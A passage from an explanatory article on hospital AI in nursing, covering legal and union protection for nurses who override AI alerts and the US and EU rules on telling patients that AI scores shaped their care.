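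Wells and Park also reject the idea of a nurse shortage and blame understaffing on cost-cutting. HCA cites an industry-wide shortage as a reason for building Timpani. If Wells and Park are right, better scheduling can't fix understaffing, because it only moves the same nurses around. But even a well-staffed hospital needs a schedule, and someone has to be able to correct it.

### Protection for a nurse who says no

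National Nurses United wants protection for nurses who override AI advice, but most of that protection does not yet exist. *AI is already here. Are nurses being left out?*, a Nurse Ascent newsletter summarising a Healthcare Brew article, notes that most state policies on health AI deal with safety, transparency and oversight by physicians, and largely leave out the effect on nurses. Oregon forbids companies to give software the title of nurse, but this does not protect a nurse who disagrees with the software.

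Older laws give some protection, whether or not AI is involved. In California, a hospital may not retaliate against a nurse for complaining about the quality or safety of care. Texas protects a nurse who refuses to do something that would break nursing rules, if she gives that reason when she refuses. Both laws fit a case like Hart's fairly well, because he objected to a specific danger, but they fit less well when a nurse only thinks an alert is a waste of time, or when a manager punishes her indirectly through a poor punctuality record.

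A union contract can set specific rules for how a model is used. The one at UC Davis provided for a discussion with nurses before launch, and others could bar discipline when staff override a model in good faith and record their reason. Hospitals without a union could put the same protection in their policies. It should also cover nurses who follow an alert and turn out to be wrong, or staff will learn that overriding is safer for them.

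Nurses disagree about how strongly to oppose AI in hospitals. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes National Nurses United as far more adversarial than most American unions, many of which ask for a say in how employers introduce AI. The union still doesn't rule out that AI could help its members.

### Must anyone tell the patient?

In most places, a hospital doesn't have to tell a patient that a score helped determine their care. American consent law generally covers the risks and alternatives of a treatment, and courts have not established that it also covers the software behind a recommendation. A few newer rules deal with AI directly.

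| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the patient must learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Texas SB 1188** | In force since September 2025 | That a practitioner is using AI for diagnosis, including advice on treatment based on the patient's record |
| **Texas HB 149** | In force since January 2026 | That they are interacting with AI in connection with their care; in an emergency, the notice can come later |
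| **California AB 3030** | In force since January 2025 | That generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed professional reviewed it |
| **EU AI Act, Article 26** | Applies from 2 December 2027 | That a high-risk system on the Annex III list is making or assisting a decision about them |

SB 1188 comes closest to covering a sepsis or deterioration alert. HB 149 may not cover a score that runs in the background, because the patient never interacts with it. California's law doesn't cover risk scores. In Europe, the duty to inform will apply to emergency triage and decisions on eligibility for public health services, but not automatically to every ward score that counts as a medical device. A fixed points table such as NEWS2 would probably fall outside all four laws.

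The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend telling patients when AI directly affects their care. A sentence in the admission papers might satisfy that recommendation, but few patients would read it. It would be more useful to tell a patient with a score of 0 that his next check may be 12 hours away and which button to press if he feels worse before then.
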